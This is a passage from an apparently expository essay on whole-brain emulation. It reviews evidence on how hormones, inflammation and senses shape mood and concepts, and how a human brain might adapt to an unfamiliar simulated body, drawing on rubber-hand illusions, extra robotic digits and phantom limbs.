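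People can probably learn to avoid bad bets without much feedback from the body. This is compatible with Damasio's hypothesis if the brain can imitate bodily reactions, as he suggests, but the hypothesis then no longer predicts that an emulation without a body would start making foolish decisions as soon as it was switched on.

### A few hours of inflammation

Experiments that cause inflammation provide some of the best evidence from healthy people that chemistry outside the brain can change mood. Researchers inject a tiny amount of endotoxin, a substance from the outer membrane of bacteria that provokes the immune system without causing an infection. *Interleukin-8 and depressive responses to an inflammatory challenge* describes a typical trial, in which people were randomly given endotoxin or salt water and rated their mood and sense of social disconnection about once an hour for six hours.

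A common dose is 0.8 billionths of a gram per kilogram of body weight. In *Preexisting mild sleep disturbance as a vulnerability factor for inflammation-induced depressed mood*, this dose raised interleukin-6, an immune signalling molecule, about tenfold, to a level that may be comparable to that in rheumatoid arthritis. People start to feel ill, tired and low after two or three hours, and most of these effects are gone within six hours, according to *Inflammatory models of depression in rodents and humans*.

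Even small studies have found that inflammation worsens mood. *Effects of acute systemic inflammation* found that 15 healthy young men had lower mood after endotoxin than after a placebo. In 2009 Neil Harrison and colleagues gave 16 men a typhoid vaccine, which causes much milder inflammation. Three hours after the vaccine, the men's mood was worse than it was after an injection of salt water. In 2010 Naomi Eisenberger and colleagues found that endotoxin also made people feel more disconnected from others, though Tristen Inagaki and colleagues later found that inflammation increased people's desire to be near someone they were close to.

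Volunteers who feel feverish can guess that they did not get the salt-water placebo, so expectation may account for some of the change in mood. It is less likely to explain the results of *Inflammatory Exposure and Depression in Older Adults With Insomnia*, a trial with 53 people who had insomnia and 107 who did not. Endotoxin raised immune signals by similar amounts in both groups. The group with insomnia became more depressed after endotoxin and was still somewhat low at the last measurement. Over the whole session, the group without insomnia was no more depressed after endotoxin than after a placebo.

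The same signal from a body simulator could therefore make one emulated person miserable and leave another almost unaffected, depending on the state of the scanned brain. Inflammation also affects decisions. Mehrhof and colleagues cite experiments in which inflammation made people less willing to work for rewards, and others in which anti-inflammatory treatment made depressed patients with high inflammation more willing.

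Low levels of some immune molecules help to regulate sleep, so it would be safer to simulate them at a healthy person's resting level than to leave out the immune system so that the emulated person never felt ill. These experiments all raise inflammation above normal, so none of them tests the effect of removing the immune system.

### Hormones that affect more than appetite

Several hormones that control eating also act on the brain's reward system. Ghrelin, which the stomach releases during fasting, makes rodents work harder for food and increases the release of dopamine, a chemical involved in motivation. Leptin, which comes from fat tissue, reduces the appeal of food. Mehrhof and colleagues report that rodents show depression-like behaviour when they lack working leptin signals or insulin receptors.

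There is less evidence from humans, and it is less consistent. Some studies found low ghrelin in depressed people, another found high ghrelin in severe depression, and others found no difference. Researchers have run a few experiments with liraglutide, a drug that imitates the gut hormone GLP-1. In one, it made people learn associations faster. In another, it restored the motivating effect of hunger in people whose bodies had become less sensitive to insulin.

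An emulated person without these hormones might lose interest in more than food, but nobody knows how much more. Holding them all at the levels found just after a meal would avoid constant hunger, but might also remove some of the normal rise and fall of motivation through the day.

### What to do about cortisol

Suppose a team building an emulation could set cortisol to zero, hold it constant or vary it over the day.

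Addison's disease, in which the adrenal glands fail, is the closest human parallel to emulating a brain without the body's hormones. Patients become exhausted, lose weight, and often feel low or irritable. Without treatment they die. Much of the danger comes from low blood pressure and disturbed levels of salt and sugar, which a body simulator could keep normal. But cortisol also acts directly on neurons involved in memory and emotion, and the emulated neurons would still lack it. The emulated hypothalamus would also keep releasing substances that normally raise cortisol. One of them, corticotropin-releasing hormone, causes anxious behaviour when researchers inject it into animals' brains.

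The second option avoids the deficiency but gets the timing wrong. In *Glucocorticoid ultradian rhythmicity differentially regulates mood and resting state networks* (2021), Kalafatakis, Russell and colleagues gave 15 healthy men a drug that blocked their own cortisol production, then replaced the hormone in three patterns for five days each, always at about 20 milligrams a day. In the first pattern, a pump delivered a pulse every three hours, with larger pulses in the morning, as healthy adrenal glands do. In the second, a pump delivered a smooth flow that rose and fell over the day without pulses. In the third, the men took three tablets a day.

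A constant supply of 20 milligrams a day would be about 0.83 milligrams an hour. The smooth pump delivered 2 milligrams an hour between two and eight in the morning and 0.1 between eight in the evening and two in the morning. A constant supply would give the emulated person less than half the usual amount before breakfast and about eight times the usual amount at bedtime. Nobody in the trial was dosed this way. People with Cushing's syndrome, whose cortisol stays high at night, often become depressed and sleep badly, but they also have too much cortisol overall.

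The men's mood differed even between the two pumps. On the smooth-flow pump, they felt more vigorous in the morning, but their mood declined during the day. On the pulsed pump, they were more tired in the morning, but their mood improved during the day. On tablets, their mood hardly changed over the day. The study was exploratory, with few people and many comparisons, so these patterns may not replicate.

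*Dynamics of ACTH and Cortisol Secretion and Implications for Disease* reports that men in the same research programme interpreted ambiguous cues more negatively when their cortisol was not pulsed. Patients may benefit from pulses too. *Ultradian hydrocortisone replacement alters neuronal processing, emotional ambiguity, affect and fatigue* describes a six-week trial in which people with adrenal insufficiency had less fatigue and better mood on pulsed cortisol, but no better working memory.

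The way cortisol binds to its receptors helps explain why the same dose can have different effects. A simple formula gives the share of receptors that are occupied:

share occupied = C / (C + K)

Here C is the cortisol level and K is the level at which half the receptors are occupied. The brain has two main kinds of cortisol receptor, and one binds the hormone roughly ten times as tightly as the other. In arbitrary units, let K be 0.5 for the tighter-binding receptor and 5 for the other.

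At a constant level of 5, cortisol occupies 91 per cent of the tight receptors and 50 per cent of the loose ones. If the level instead alternates between 1 and 9, with equal time at each, the average is still 5. Occupancy of the tight receptors then moves between 67 and 95 per cent, while occupancy of the loose ones moves between 17 and 64 per cent and averages only 40. A simulator that held cortisol constant at the correct daily average would therefore activate the loose receptors too much and remove the periods when they are mostly unoccupied.

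The third option, varying cortisol over the day, is therefore the best of the three, preferably with pulses. The body simulator should also let the emulated brain raise cortisol under stress, since on a fixed daily schedule cortisol would not rise after an argument or a fright.

Thyroid hormone needs less precise simulation. Its main form lasts about a week in the blood, so people without a thyroid gland who take one tablet a day have nearly constant levels, and most of them do well. But leaving the hormone out would be a serious mistake, because a severe deficiency slows thought and movement and often causes depression. In 1949 the physician Richard Asher described 14 patients whose deficiency had made them psychotic, most of whom recovered when they took thyroid extract. These effects take weeks or months to develop in a living person, so an emulation without thyroid hormone might seem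 well for its first few days.

Other deficiency diseases might not affect an emulated brain. People who lack thiamine (vitamin B1) can become confused and lose the ability to form new memories, because neurons need it to turn sugar into energy. If engineers design the emulator so that neurons always have enough energy, they can leave thiamine out. They can't leave out cortisol or thyroid hormone, because both change how healthy neurons behave.

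### Is body chemistry the easy part?

Sandberg and Bostrom estimated in 2008 that the human metabolome, the full set of the body's small molecules, contains 2,000 to 2,500 compounds. Most of their levels change no faster than about once a second. A model of body chemistry would therefore be "relatively simple" compared with the brain, though they warned that it would become more complex if it had to include interactions between proteins, which one estimate put at about 650,000.

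The count of small molecules has since grown almost a hundredfold. The first version of the Human Metabolome Database, one source for the 2008 figure, listed 2,180 compounds. *HMDB 5.0* (Wishart, Guo and colleagues, 2021) describes a version with 217,920. Most of the additions probably make no difference to an emulation. About 93,000 of the compounds new to that version are oxidised fats or cardiolipins (fats found mainly in the membranes of mitochondria). Most of these new fats are listed because biochemists expect them to exist, though no one has measured them.

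A computer could easily handle even the longer list. Updating every compound once a second would take about 218,000 updates a second, while an emulator would have to update each of the human brain's synapses, which number on the order of 100 trillion, many times a second.

Finding the right rules for the updates would be much harder. Insulin, for instance, quiets dopamine neurons in the midbrain but increases dopamine release in the ventral striatum, which those neurons supply. A model therefore has to include insulin's effect in each place, and the same is true of every other hormone that matters. The number of small molecules is also a poor guide to how much work this would take, because the metabolome normally leaves out proteins such as insulin, leptin and interleukin-6.

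Sandberg and Bostrom think it is probably crucial to model all the substances in the brain that adjust how neurons respond, and call this "a sizeable challenge". Many hormones from the body also adjust how neurons respond, so their chemistry will not be easy to model accurately, though it may take little computing power to simulate.

People who have lost their pituitary gland, which controls several other glands, can live for decades on a few replacement hormones taken in crude daily doses. Many of them complain of fatigue, but they hold down jobs and remain recognisably themselves. A body simulator might therefore need only a few dozen well-chosen signals. However, these patients still have a working liver, gut and immune system, which produce and regulate thousands of other substances without anyone having to know how they do it.

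## Does a mind need senses to form its concepts and character?

Most locked-in patients and people on replacement hormones grew up with working bodies. They learned to speak, recognise faces and plan a day before they fell ill, and they kept most of what they had learned. Without a body to learn with, they might never have developed these abilities. A person may therefore need a body much more to develop a mind than to keep one.

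An emulation of an adult only has to keep its mind, because x in the state equation already contains the effects of decades of seeing, touching and moving when the brain is scanned. Engineers could instead start from a newborn's brain, or from a model of an embryo's, and let the emulation grow up in software. Then x would contain very little learning at the start, and the emulation would have to learn the rest from its input. Most of the evidence that minds need senses comes from young animals and children, so it applies to an emulation that has to grow up but may not apply to an emulated adult.

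### How words get their meaning

In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked how the symbols in a computer could have any meaning of their own. He compared the problem to learning Chinese from a dictionary written only in Chinese, where every definition leads to more unknown words. A clever learner might work out which words have similar meanings without finding out what any of them refers to. *An Essay concerning machine understanding* (2024) quotes Harnad's complaint that the meaning of a computer's symbols is "parasitic on the meanings in our heads".

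Harnad called this the symbol grounding problem. It resembles John Searle's Chinese room (1980), a thought experiment in which someone who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following a rule book. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) explains that Searle's objection also covered artificial neural networks, while Harnad's covered only systems that work purely by manipulating symbols. Harnad also thought the problem could be solved.

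*Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) describes Harnad's solution, which relies on two kinds of sensory representation. Iconic representations preserve what a thing looks or sounds like, so a person can judge how much two things differ. Categorical representations keep only the features that identify a type of thing, such as a horse. A basic set of words gets its meaning from these representations, and people can define the rest by combining words. In Harnad's best-known example, someone who has seen horses and stripes can learn the word "zebra" from the description "a striped horse" and then recognise a zebra at first sight.

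An emulated adult would start with concepts already grounded in sensory experience. The scan would copy the visual areas of the brain and their connections to the language areas, and turning off the cameras would not immediately erase those connections. If engineers later sent the right signals down the optic nerve, the emulated person should still recognize a horse. An emulation that grew up with only a text channel would be more like someone trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese-only dictionary, unless language carries enough information about the world to make up for the missing senses.

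### Kittens that saw without walking

Sight alone may not be enough to learn how to use vision. In 1963 Richard Held and Alan Hein raised kittens in the dark, apart from three hours a day in a lit carousel. In each pair, one kitten walked and a system of levers carried the other along, so both saw much the same things but only the walking kitten controlled what it saw. Held and Hein then tested them on a visual cliff, which looks like a shallow step on one side and a steep drop on the other. The kittens that had walked could tell the sides apart, but those that had been carried showed no sign of it.

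Held concluded that animals learn to guide their movements by sight when they discover how each movement changes what they see, which requires a closed loop. In 1970 Hein and colleagues tested whether riding had simply made the kittens passive by letting each kitten use one eye while it walked and the other while it rode. The kittens later passed the cliff test with the eye they had used while walking and failed it with the other. In another experiment, kittens that had only ridden were allowed to walk. They learned to stretch out a paw towards an approaching surface, but needed more hours of practice than kittens that had walked from the start.

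Other researchers had trouble repeating the carousel result. In 1988 Richard Walk and colleagues suggested that the riders had been bored. In their study, some kittens that could not walk around watched toy cars race on a track, and others drove a small cart by lifting their heads. Both groups learned to judge depth, but kittens that had as much light and nothing to hold their attention did not. Boredom might explain the one-eye experiment too, if the kittens paid less attention whenever they were passengers.

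On either explanation, an emulation that grew up watching a recording of the world might not learn to see properly. It would need surroundings that responded to it, or at least kept it interested. Held believed that adults maintain their coordination by the same process, so an emulated adult might grow clumsy if their movements no longer changed what they saw. But the kittens had never learned to judge depth, so the experiments do not show whether an adult would forget, or how quickly.

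### What people born blind know about colour

The philosopher John Locke thought that a blind person could learn to say that marigolds are yellow but might believe that yellow was a texture. Marina Bedny's group at Johns Hopkins University has tested how much people born blind know about appearance. Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019), in *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, gave 20 people born blind and two groups of sighted people cards naming 30 animals, and asked them to sort the cards by shape, by skin texture and by colour.

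The researchers measured how closely the blind and sighted groups agreed, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no relation. Agreement was 0.81 for shape, 0.77 for texture and only 0.35 for colour. Sighted people put polar bears, sheep and swans together because they are white, while blind people formed no such groups.

Kim and colleagues concluded from this pattern that blind people mostly infer what an animal looks like from what kind of animal it is. Anyone who knows that a robin is a bird can infer that it has wings and feathers, but not what colour it is, since crows and swans are both birds and differ in colour. If blind people instead learned about appearance by remembering what sighted people tell them, they should have known colour best, because it was the easiest of the three properties for sighted people to put into words.

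Reasoning of this kind leaves some gaps. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* notes that blind and sighted people both knew that elephants and rhinos are bigger than bears and cows, but only sighted people judged bears to be bigger than cows. *Neural specialization for 'visual' concepts emerges in the absence of vision* reports that the two groups also differ about which birds resemble each other, but agree more about places such as swamps and bays.

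Blind people understand the principles behind colour better than they know the colours of particular animals. In a later experiment by Bedny's group, people born blind understood as well as sighted people why two bananas are likely to be the same colour, according to the National Eye Institute's *Johns Hopkins upends adage that blind people lack deep knowledge* (2021). *Early Production of Imperceptible Words by Infants and Toddlers* reports that blind adults also judge the meanings of words such as "sparkle" and "glimpse" almost exactly as sighted adults do.

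Blind and sighted people seem to store knowledge of colour differently. *Towards Strong Inference in Research on Embodiment* reports that when people compared colour words in a brain scanner, activity reflected the similarity between colours in the visual cortex of sighted people and in language-related areas of blind people. A brain can therefore support sensible conversation about colour even if the person has never seen any.

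But people born blind lack only one sense. They can learn shapes and sizes by touch, and they grow up with people who talk to them about objects they are handling together. An emulation that grew up with no senses would never have perceived any property of the world, just as people born blind have never perceived colour, and it would have no experience of touch or sound to reason from.

### Learning from text alone

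Researchers have started to use large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to test how much a learner can get from words alone. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared four models' ratings of about 4,400 words with people's ratings. Some questions were about general qualities, such as how exciting a thing is or how easy it is to picture. Others were about the senses and movement, such as how much people experience a flower by smelling it or with their torso.

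For each model and quality, the researchers checked whether the model's ratings were about as close to a person's as two people's ratings are to each other. The models met this standard in 16 of 28 comparisons on general qualities, 4 of 24 on the senses and 2 of 20 on movement. The two models trained on images as well as text were closer to people on questions about vision. But one of them, GPT-4, was also newer and more capable than its text-only counterpart, GPT-3.5, so the images may not be the only reason. All four models are now several generations old, and current ones might do better.

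Ma and Narayanan (2026), in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, argue that a learner could be intelligent without a body. They define intelligence as motivation, the ability to predict, an understanding of cause and effect, and learning from experience. In their view, prediction needs no grounding, and the other three need only surroundings, physical or digital, that respond consistently to what the learner does. They imagine a language model that earns money online by writing and selling software, tries different methods, and keeps the ones that pay best.

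Ma and Narayanan concede that understanding how physical objects behave may require a body, but they don't consider this understanding necessary for intelligence. They also set emotion aside as a human trait that an intelligent system doesn't need. That is reasonable for a definition of intelligence, but healthy behaviour includes a normal range of mood. An emulated person could meet all four of their conditions and still be severely depressed.

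A model trained on text is a poor stand-in for an emulated brain. An emulated adult would have learned what a flower is by smelling and picking flowers, so the weak ratings of text-only models do not suggest that the emulated person would lack such concepts. The models also do not show how an emulated infant would develop with text alone, because Xu and colleagues note that GPT-3 trained on as much text as a person could read in 20,000 years, and people with bodies wrote that text.

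Even if a language model works well for years on text alone, that is no evidence that an emulated person could stay sane with only a text channel. The model has no brainstem that regulates breathing, no hunger circuits and no balance system that relies on signals from the inner ear, so it loses nothing by running on text. An emulated brain would have all of these, and text would not supply the signals they normally receive.

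### Growing up in an institution

Children need more than working senses to develop normally. The best evidence comes from the Bucharest Early Intervention Project, which began in 2001, when many abandoned children in Romania lived in large institutions. These institutions had few caregivers per child, rigid routines and little for the children to do. The researchers recruited 136 children aged about six months to two and a half years, after excluding those with serious medical conditions. They drew slips of paper from a hat to decide which half would go to foster families and which would stay in ordinary care.

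*Foster care leads to sustained cognitive gains following severe early deprivation* (Humphreys, King and colleagues, 2022) reports that, at 18, children assigned to foster families had an average IQ of 73, compared with 65 for those assigned to stay in institutions. Because the assignment was random, foster care almost certainly caused this difference. The difference probably understates the harm of staying in an institution, because all but 13 of the children assigned to stay had also moved to families by then.

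Young people from the same city who had never lived in an institution averaged 95. The cause of this larger gap is less clear, since the abandoned children may also have had worse care before birth. But the foster children had spent an average of nearly two years in institutions before they moved, and a good family afterwards did not bring most of them up to the comparison group's level.

The project also found effects on character and mental health. *A Comprehensive Multilevel Analysis of the Bucharest Early Intervention Project* (2023) combined 7,088 measurements from nearly 20 years and found that foster care had its largest effects on IQ and attachment disorders. Children with these disorders do not turn to a caregiver for comfort or are overfamiliar with strangers. *Foster Care Leads to Lower Irritability Among Adolescents* reports that the fostered children were also less irritable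 as teenagers.

These children could see, hear, touch and move. Above all, they lacked an adult who knew them and responded to them, although the institutions also gave them little to explore. Humphreys and colleagues estimated that better caregiving accounted for about half of the effect of foster care on IQ, and they could not rule out that better food or schools explained part of the rest. The project therefore measures social deprivation at least as much as sensory deprivation, and cannot show how much harm too little sensation would do by itself.

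An emulation that began as an infant would probably need more than an excellent body simulator. People would also have to bring it up, which would take years of its own time and a great deal of their attention. An emulated adult would already have had a childhood, good or bad. Adults in the longest sensory deprivation experiments usually recovered their motivation within about a week, while the Bucharest children still showed the effects of deprivation at 18. But the children were deprived for far longer, so age may explain only part of the difference.

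### What fades when a sense is lost

An emulated adult might start with a full set of concepts and then lose some through disuse. The closest comparison is people who go blind as adults. Oliver Sacks, writing in The New Yorker (2003), described John Hull, an academic in England who became completely blind at 48 after years of failing sight. Over the next few years, Hull lost almost all his visual images and memories, except in dreams. He could no longer picture the numeral 3 unless he traced it in the air with a finger. Despite this state, which he called "deep blindness", he kept teaching and dictated a journal that became a well-known book.

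Hull may not be typical. In an interview for Web of Stories, Sacks recalls that when he first wrote about Hull, blind readers sent him puzzled and sometimes angry letters. Some who had not seen for decades said they still lived in an intensely visual world. Sacks also met Zoltan Torey, who was blinded in an accident at 21. Torey practised visualising things and became so good that he replaced the gutters on his roof by himself.

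Dreams provide more systematic evidence. *The sensory construction of dreams and nightmare frequency* (2014) compared four weeks of dream reports from 11 people born blind, 14 who had become blind later and 25 sighted people. Among those who had become blind later, people who had been blind longer had shorter, less clear and less colourful visual parts in their dreams. The emotions and themes of their dreams were much like those of sighted people. The study did not follow anyone over time, but the results fit the idea that images fade gradually while a person's concerns stay the same.

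Blindness also seems to impair some skills that depend on imagery. Occelli, Lin and colleagues (2014), in *Loss of form vision impairs spatial imagery*, asked people to memorise a four-by-four grid of letters, then named four of the letters and had them imagine the shape those letters made. People who had lost the ability to see shapes at age six or later did worse than sighted people. Memory for one's own life may change less. *Missing images* found only seven studies of this in blind people, mostly small, and the differences from sighted people seemed fairly subtle.

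Knowledge of what words mean may be even more durable. *Can losing the sense of smell affect odor language?* reports that people with no sense of smell did as well as others at telling real words for smells and tastes from made-up words. This is an easy test, since a person can recognise "musky" without remembering what musk smells like. But the people with no sense of smell also did as well as others at judging which smell words were similar in meaning.

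So an adult who loses one sense may lose the ability to call up its images, but usually keeps the concepts and can still use them in conversation. After a few years, an emulated person without vision might have trouble giving directions or describing a friend's face, but would probably still know what directions and faces are. If they had also lost touch and movement, they could not trace a 3 in the air as Hull did, so more of their knowledge might become hard to reach, though nobody knows how much more.

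The fading could also happen sooner than the emulation's makers expected. Hull's images took about three years to disappear. An emulation running at 100 times natural speed would live through three years in 11 days.

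## How well can a human brain control and feel a different body?

An emulated adult would have decades of practice with one body. If the new body had a different size or shape, some of that practice would no longer apply, and the body might not feel like the person's own. Experiments with fake hands, virtual limbs and robotic thumbs suggest that adults can adapt to some unfamiliar bodies within minutes. But research on amputees suggests that the brain keeps its map of the old body, perhaps for life.

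### Borrowing a rubber hand

The feeling that a hand is one's own, which psychologists call body ownership, is easy to redirect. In 1998 Matthew Botvinick and Jonathan Cohen hid each volunteer's arm behind a screen, put a rubber hand in view, and stroked the real and rubber hands with paintbrushes at the same time. Volunteers began to feel the brush where they saw it, and many reported that the rubber hand seemed to be theirs. *Multisensory and Sensorimotor Integration in the Embodied Self* explains this as an inference: only I can feel touches on my body, so if I see a hand being stroked whenever I feel a stroke, that hand is probably mine.

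The rubber hand illusion only works if what a person sees matches what they feel in both timing and position. According to *Synchronous motor imagery and visual feedback of finger movement*, the illusion usually takes 10 to 12 seconds of stroking. It fails if the rubber hand points the wrong way or lies too far from the real one, or if the seen and felt strokes are more than about 300 milliseconds apart.

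Movement works as well as touch at making people feel that a model hand is their own. Kalckert and Ehrsson (2017), in *The Onset Time of the Ownership Sensation*, tested 117 people with a model hand whose finger moved in step with their own hidden finger. The feeling of ownership began after about 23 seconds on average, and within about 50 seconds for nine people in ten. It took just as long when people moved the finger themselves as when it was moved for them, so ownership doesn't seem to require an intention to move.

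The illusion also extends to whole bodies. In 2008 Valeria Petkova and Henrik Ehrsson put cameras on the head of a shop mannequin and sent the pictures to a headset, so that volunteers looked down and saw the mannequin's body in place of their own. When the researchers touched both bodies in the same place at the same time, volunteers felt that the mannequin was their body and sweated more when a knife approached its stomach. In 2011 Björn van der Hoort and colleagues repeated this with bodies ranging from a 30-centimetre doll to a 4-metre giant. People who felt they had the doll's body judged objects to be larger and farther away.

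Some of these reports may come from suggestion, as in Orne and Scheibe's experiment with the panic button. Peter Lush and colleagues found in 2020 that people who respond strongly to hypnotic suggestion also report stronger rubber hand illusions. Ehrsson and other researchers replied that suggestibility explains much less of the difference in the illusion's strength between matched and mismatched strokes. That difference matters for building a body simulator because it shows that timing has an effect of its own.

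An emulated person would have an easier task than the volunteers in one respect. A volunteer's real hand keeps sending signals about where it is, and these conflict with the sight of the rubber hand. An emulation would receive signals only from its new body, so they could conflict only with what the brain remembers and expects. But the volunteers had to accept the rubber hand for only a few minutes, while an emulation would have to accept its new body for much longer.

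### How late can the signals be?

*Rubber Hand Illusion under Delayed Visual Feedback* (Shimada, Fukuda and Hiraki, 2009) found that the illusion was significantly stronger when people saw the touch less than 300 milliseconds after feeling it than at longer delays.

When a hand's visible movements lag behind a person's own, the person can still feel in control of it at slightly longer delays than they can feel that it is theirs. In *'Robot' Hand Illusion under Delayed Visual Feedback*, Ismail and Shimada (2016) asked 16 students to move one hand in a sensor glove while watching a virtual hand copy it. The equipment had a delay of about 90 milliseconds, and the researchers added up to 500 more. At total delays of 90 and 190 milliseconds, the students felt that the hand was theirs and that they controlled it. From 290 to 490 milliseconds, they still felt weakly in control but no longer felt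 that the hand was theirs. At 590 milliseconds, they felt neither. Ismail and Shimada recommend keeping delays below about 200 milliseconds, which fits the thresholds of 200 to 300 milliseconds that *Neural Basis of the Time Window for Subjective Motor-Auditory Integration* reports from several other experiments.

People differ in how large a timing gap between sight and touch they can tolerate before a body stops feeling like their own. D'Angelo, Lanfranco and colleagues (*Parietal alpha frequency shapes own-body perception*, 2026) had robots tap a rubber finger and a real one up to half a second apart. In one experiment with 46 people, those with a slower alpha rhythm over the parietal cortex, towards the back of the head, still felt that the rubber hand was theirs at larger gaps. When the researchers changed the speed of the rhythm with weak electrical stimulation, people's tolerance changed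 too. One emulated person might therefore be comfortable in a body that feels foreign to another. The rubber hand also felt less like people's own when the tap on it came too early, so a body simulator should not simply return every signal as fast as it can.

These limits apply in the emulation's own time. If the emulation runs at half natural speed, a real delay of 400 milliseconds will seem like 200. If it runs at ten times, a delay of 40 milliseconds will seem like 400, which is enough to lose the feeling of ownership. This only matters for outside delays, such as those from a robot or a network connection. A body simulator that slows down and speeds up together with the brain emulator adds no such delay.

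Feeling that a body is one's own is also easier than moving it well. Mohamed Thangal, More and colleagues (2026) simulated four-legged mammals that trip and must swing a foreleg forward, in *Effects of sensorimotor delays and muscle force capacity limits*. At top running speed, a one-kilogram animal has about 148 milliseconds to swing the leg. The swing took 199 milliseconds when sensory feedback continuously corrected it, but 62 when it was fully planned in advance. The simulations suggest that mammals of all sizes need prepared commands to recover from a sudden stumble.

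The brain's commands to a limb have to suit its length, weight and strength. An emulated person might feel at home in an unfamiliar body within a minute but still fall whenever they tripped, until they had learned new commands.

### Extra arms, tails and thumbs

In 2015 Andrea Stevenson Won, Jeremy Bailenson and colleagues tested how quickly people could learn to use a virtual body that responded differently to their movements. In one experiment, people popped virtual balloons, and for some of them, their real legs moved the virtual arms and their real arms moved the virtual legs. People used their legs more when leg movements were more effective. In a second experiment, some people had a long third arm attached to the chest, which they steered by rotating their wrists. They learned to hit more targets than people with two arms. The third arm could reach distant targets without a step forward,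 so the result shows that people could use an extra arm, but not that they controlled it as well as a natural one.

In 2013, William Steptoe, Anthony Steed and Mel Slater gave 32 people a virtual body with a tail. For half of them the tail followed their hips, and for the rest it moved at random. Those who could control the tail did better in a game that required using it, and felt more strongly that the whole body was theirs. People who felt this ownership were also more likely to be anxious about virtual threats to the tail and body, and to try to avoid them.

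The Third Thumb, a robotic digit worn beside the little finger, has been tested for longer. The wearer moves it by pressing down with the big toes. In 2021 Paulina Kieliba and colleagues trained 20 people with it for five days, who also wore it outside the laboratory. The participants learned to do things one-handed that normally take two hands, and could use the thumb while blindfolded or doing arithmetic. It also came to feel more like part of their bodies. Brain scans showed that the patterns of activity for the natural fingers of that hand became slightly more alike, but this change had faded in those who returned for a scan a week later.

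Beginners can use the thumb too. In a 2024 study by Dani Clode and colleagues, almost all of 596 visitors to a science exhibition, aged 3 to 96, moved objects with it in their first minute.

The toes may help by providing sensation as well as control. In 2022 Elena Amoruso and colleagues numbed people's big toes before teaching them to use the extra thumb. They still learned, probably because they could see the thumb, but they were slower to learn to move it on its own and did worse when they had to think about something else at the same time. Someone with an extra limb that sends back no feeling might therefore manage simple tasks but find them tiring, much as Ian Waterman does with his own arms.

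In all these experiments, people controlled the new body part by moving their hips, wrists or toes, so nobody had to find a previously unused command in the brain. An emulated person with eight arms could perhaps learn to steer some of them with their toes, but would then have less control of their toes. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest another option, a virtual brain-computer interface, which would read signals directly from the emulated brain with perfect clarity and no surgical risk. It could give each new arm its own source of commands, but the person would still have to learn to produce them, and any signals sent back would have to be in a form the receiving neurons could use.

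Cochlear implants are the best evidence that adults can learn to interpret a new kind of input over months and years. An implant uses roughly 12 to 24 electrodes to do the work of about 3,500 sensory hair cells. Adults who have lost their hearing often hear voices as robotic or squeaky when the device is first switched on. Most understand speech much better after several months, though music often remains disappointing.

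Even so, the implant's signals are only partly new to the brain. Surgeons place the electrodes so that high and low sounds reach the parts of the nerve that normally carry them, and these recipients already know what speech sounds like. People who were born deaf and get an implant as adults usually understand much less speech. A crude body simulator might therefore be good enough for an emulated adult if each type of signal arrives on its usual nerve and in its usual order. Bat sonar or a fish's electric sense would be a much harder test, because the human brain has no nerve for either and no memories of them.

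### The missing hand is still on the map

The cortex contains orderly maps of the body for touch and movement. In the touch map, the area for the hand lies next to the area for the face. After researchers cut off sensation from a monkey's arm, touching its face activated the area that had served the hand. Many neuroscientists concluded that neighbouring areas soon take over an unused part of the map. If so, an emulated brain might reorganise its map to suit whatever body it was given.

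Studies of people with amputations also seemed to support this. *Reassessing cortical reorganization in the primary sensorimotor cortex following arm amputation* reports that the lip area on the side of the brain that had served the missing hand had shifted by an average of 7.8 millimetres compared with the other side. But most amputees continue to feel the missing limb, called a phantom limb, and many can move it at will. Kikkert, Kolasinski and colleagues (2016), in *Revealing the neural fingerprints of a missing hand*, asked amputees to move their phantom fingers in a powerful scanner and found separate brain areas for individual fingers decades after the amputation.

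Neither study could compare a person's map after surgery with their map from before it. Schone, Maimon-Mor and colleagues (2025), in *Stable cortical body maps before and after arm amputation*, made this comparison in three adults who had an arm amputated. Each was scanned twice before the operation while tapping single fingers and pursing their lips. All three repeated the tasks with their phantom fingers three and six months after the operation, one did so again after a year and a half, and another after five years.

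The maps hardly changed. The correlation between a finger's activity patterns before surgery and six months after was 0.68 to 0.91, within the range for people who had kept both arms. Schone and colleagues also trained a computer program on the earlier scans to tell which finger a person was moving. It identified phantom finger movements with 90 per cent accuracy after a year and a half in one person, and 67 per cent after five years in another, who had had trouble moving the hand before surgery, both well above chance. Activity for the lips had not spread into the hand's area, and maps from 26 people who had lost an arm an average of 23.5 years earlier looked similar.

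Schone and colleagues think earlier researchers went wrong partly because they tested only the remaining body parts. Monkeys can't report feeling a phantom hand, and when researchers can't ask about the missing hand, its brain area will seem to belong to whichever other body part produces the strongest response there, however weak.

In Scientific American's *The Brain's Map of the Body Is Surprisingly Stable*, Tamar Makin, who worked on the study, calls it "the most decisive direct evidence" that the map survives. The evidence is strong, but it comes from only three people, all of whom had vivid phantom limbs they could move. Muscles in what remained of their arms also tightened when they moved their phantom fingers, so the brain was still sending commands and perhaps getting some sensation back. A simulated body with no trace of an arm would have no such muscles to receive commands or return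 sensation. Schone and colleagues also note that other researchers have found remapping in children, so the result may not apply to an emulation that grew up in an unusual body.

The brain's map of the body may not depend entirely on experience. In 2000, Peter Brugger and colleagues described a woman born without forearms or legs who had felt phantom versions of them for as long as she could remember. When the researchers stimulated her motor cortex, she felt her phantom fingers move.

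But people can change how a phantom limb feels to them when it moves. In 2009, Moseley and Brugger asked seven people who had lost an arm to practise twisting the phantom wrist in a way that is impossible for a real wrist. Four succeeded, and they reported that the phantom wrist had changed shape to allow the movement. Some ordinary movements of the phantom then became harder. So a brain can keep its map of a missing hand and still learn to feel that hand differently.

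### What would a person feel in a snake's body?

If engineers gave an emulated person the body of a snake, the emulated brain would still have the brain areas for both hands, copied in the scan, and could still send commands to those hands. Judging by the amputees, the person would probably feel two phantom arms and two phantom legs. They might reach for a door handle with a phantom hand, or feel their phantom arms pressed against their sides as they crawled through a pipe.

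Phantoms of this kind would not by themselves make someone unhealthy. Amputees know that the limb is gone, and most live with the sensation without becoming confused. Pain is a more serious concern, since most amputees feel it in the phantom at some point. In 2014 a team including the pain researcher Marshall Devor injected leg amputees with local anaesthetic near the spine, where the nerves from the missing leg enter. The phantom pain temporarily went away in most of them. This suggests that much of the pain comes from abnormal signals in the damaged nerves, though not all researchers agree. A body simulator could keep the unused nerves firing at their normal resting rate, which might prevent that pain.

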